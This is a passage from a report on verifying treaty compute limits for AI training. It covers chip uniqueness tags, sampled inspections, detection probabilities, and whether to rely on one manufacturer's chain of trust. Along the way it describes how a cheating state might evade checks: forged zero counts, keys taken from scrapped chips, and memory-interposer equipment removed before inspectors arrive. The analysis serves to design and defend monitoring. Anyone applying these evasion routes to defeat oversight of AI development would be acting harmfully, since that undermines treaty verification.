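| 33 | 1% | 95.0% | 73.6% | 20.9% |
| 325 | 10% | 59.9% | 4.5% | almost zero |
| 3,250 | 100% | 0.1% | almost zero | almost zero |

The inspector would have to check 6,175 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false report, but five would be enough if there were 3,250 false reports. Inspection therefore works well with uniqueness tags, which force the owner to make thousands of small false reports instead of a single large one, because the inspector only has to find one of them.

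These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a false report. If the inspector recognises one with probability *d*, the chance of missing them all is about (1 − *d* × *k*/*N*)ᵐ. With *d* at 10 per cent, the chance that 60 inspections miss all 3,250 false reports is still less than 5 per cent.

Shavit uses nearly the same formula for a different design, in which chips save snapshots of a model's weights at random times. In that design, *d* is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot. If a chip saves one every ten days on average, *d* is 95 per cent after a month. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of finding, among 100,000 H100s, a chip used in a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

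A government could spread the false reports over several companies to make them harder to find. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one fleet. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 3,250 false reports among ten million chips would require about 9,200 inspections a quarter. Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 37 inspectors would be enough.

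#### What the inspector compares

The verifier should draw the sample from the public tags, and only after the owner has handed over the proof. Otherwise, the owner could falsify only the reports that it knew were safe. For each tag drawn, the owner has to produce the chip. Shavit suggests moving chips to a neutral site if the owner doesn't want inspectors in its data centre. The inspector can then compare:

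1. the chip's serial number with the one in its certificate;
2. the tag that the chip computes for that quarter with the tag in the proof;
3. the count stored in the chip with the count in the usage report, which the owner reveals for this chip only;
4. that count with outside records, such as the server's power use;
5. the casing, seals and firmware with those of an untouched chip.

An invented chip is caught immediately because the owner has no chip to show. A forged zero fails the third comparison if the real count is still in the chip. An owner who could also alter the stored count would still have to get past the power records and the physical examination. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, but that may be too optimistic. The equipment used in the 2025 attacks sat between a server's processor and its memory, and a technician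 could remove it before the inspector arrived.

The inspector should also pick some chips from the data centre floor and look for their tags in the proof. If the owner has replaced busy chips' reports with ones signed by keys from scrapped chips, those busy chips will have no tags there.

Sixty inspections reveal the identities and counts of less than 1 per cent of the fleet. The owner gives up a little privacy to give the other side more reason to believe the proof.

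### One chain of trust or several

All the certificates in the threshold proof trace back to one manufacturer. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers this the hardest part of trusted hardware to accept, and thinks rival states probably couldn't rely only on manufacturers based in one country.

Gloria Z estimates that just 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in about 100 days. Hiding that much computing in the fleet of 6,500 would take 325 keys instead of 3,250.

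Cankaya concludes that verification should have "no single chain of trust", because states are unlikely to believe that a commercial supplier can resist foreign governments, let alone its own. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The threshold proof belongs to the first layer, and they list untrusted suppliers among that layer's severe problems.

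The case for using several checks depends on the checks failing independently. If two checks each miss a violation 20 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But a signed usage report and a signed location report from the same GPU would both fail if someone stole that GPU's key, so the second report adds very little protection against key theft.

One objection is that all this asks for too much. A state that secretly breaks a treaty wants to stay in it and appear compliant. Cankaya, although in favour of several layers, cites a 2007 paper by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell on such covert cheats, who are deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Five inspections would have a 97 per cent chance of catching a thief with 3,250 keys. A thief with one key would probably escape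 detection, but could hide computing equal to only 0.03 per cent of the limit. On this view, the parties could accept a single manufacturer's certificates and a few inspectors.

This is a strong reply for a quarterly limit, but it has weak points. A state can practise its attack in secret on its own chips until it works reliably. It may also explain away what an inspector finds. Cankaya notes that a stray bit flip can cause a hash mismatch, and wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to tell a fault from a violation. Deterrence also doesn't work on a state that no longer minds getting caught. Petrie and Aarne say that restraining such a state would take hardware that disables the chip when someone tampers with it.

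The detection odds in this reply also hold only if the inspector has some evidence that a stolen key can't forge, such as readings from a power meter that the verifier installed. If the inspector only asks the chip for its count and checks the signature, the answer depends on the same manufacturer and the same keys as the proof. A manufacturer that had built in a way to falsify counts could deceive the inspector too. The independent evidence can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to expose one lie in several thousand.
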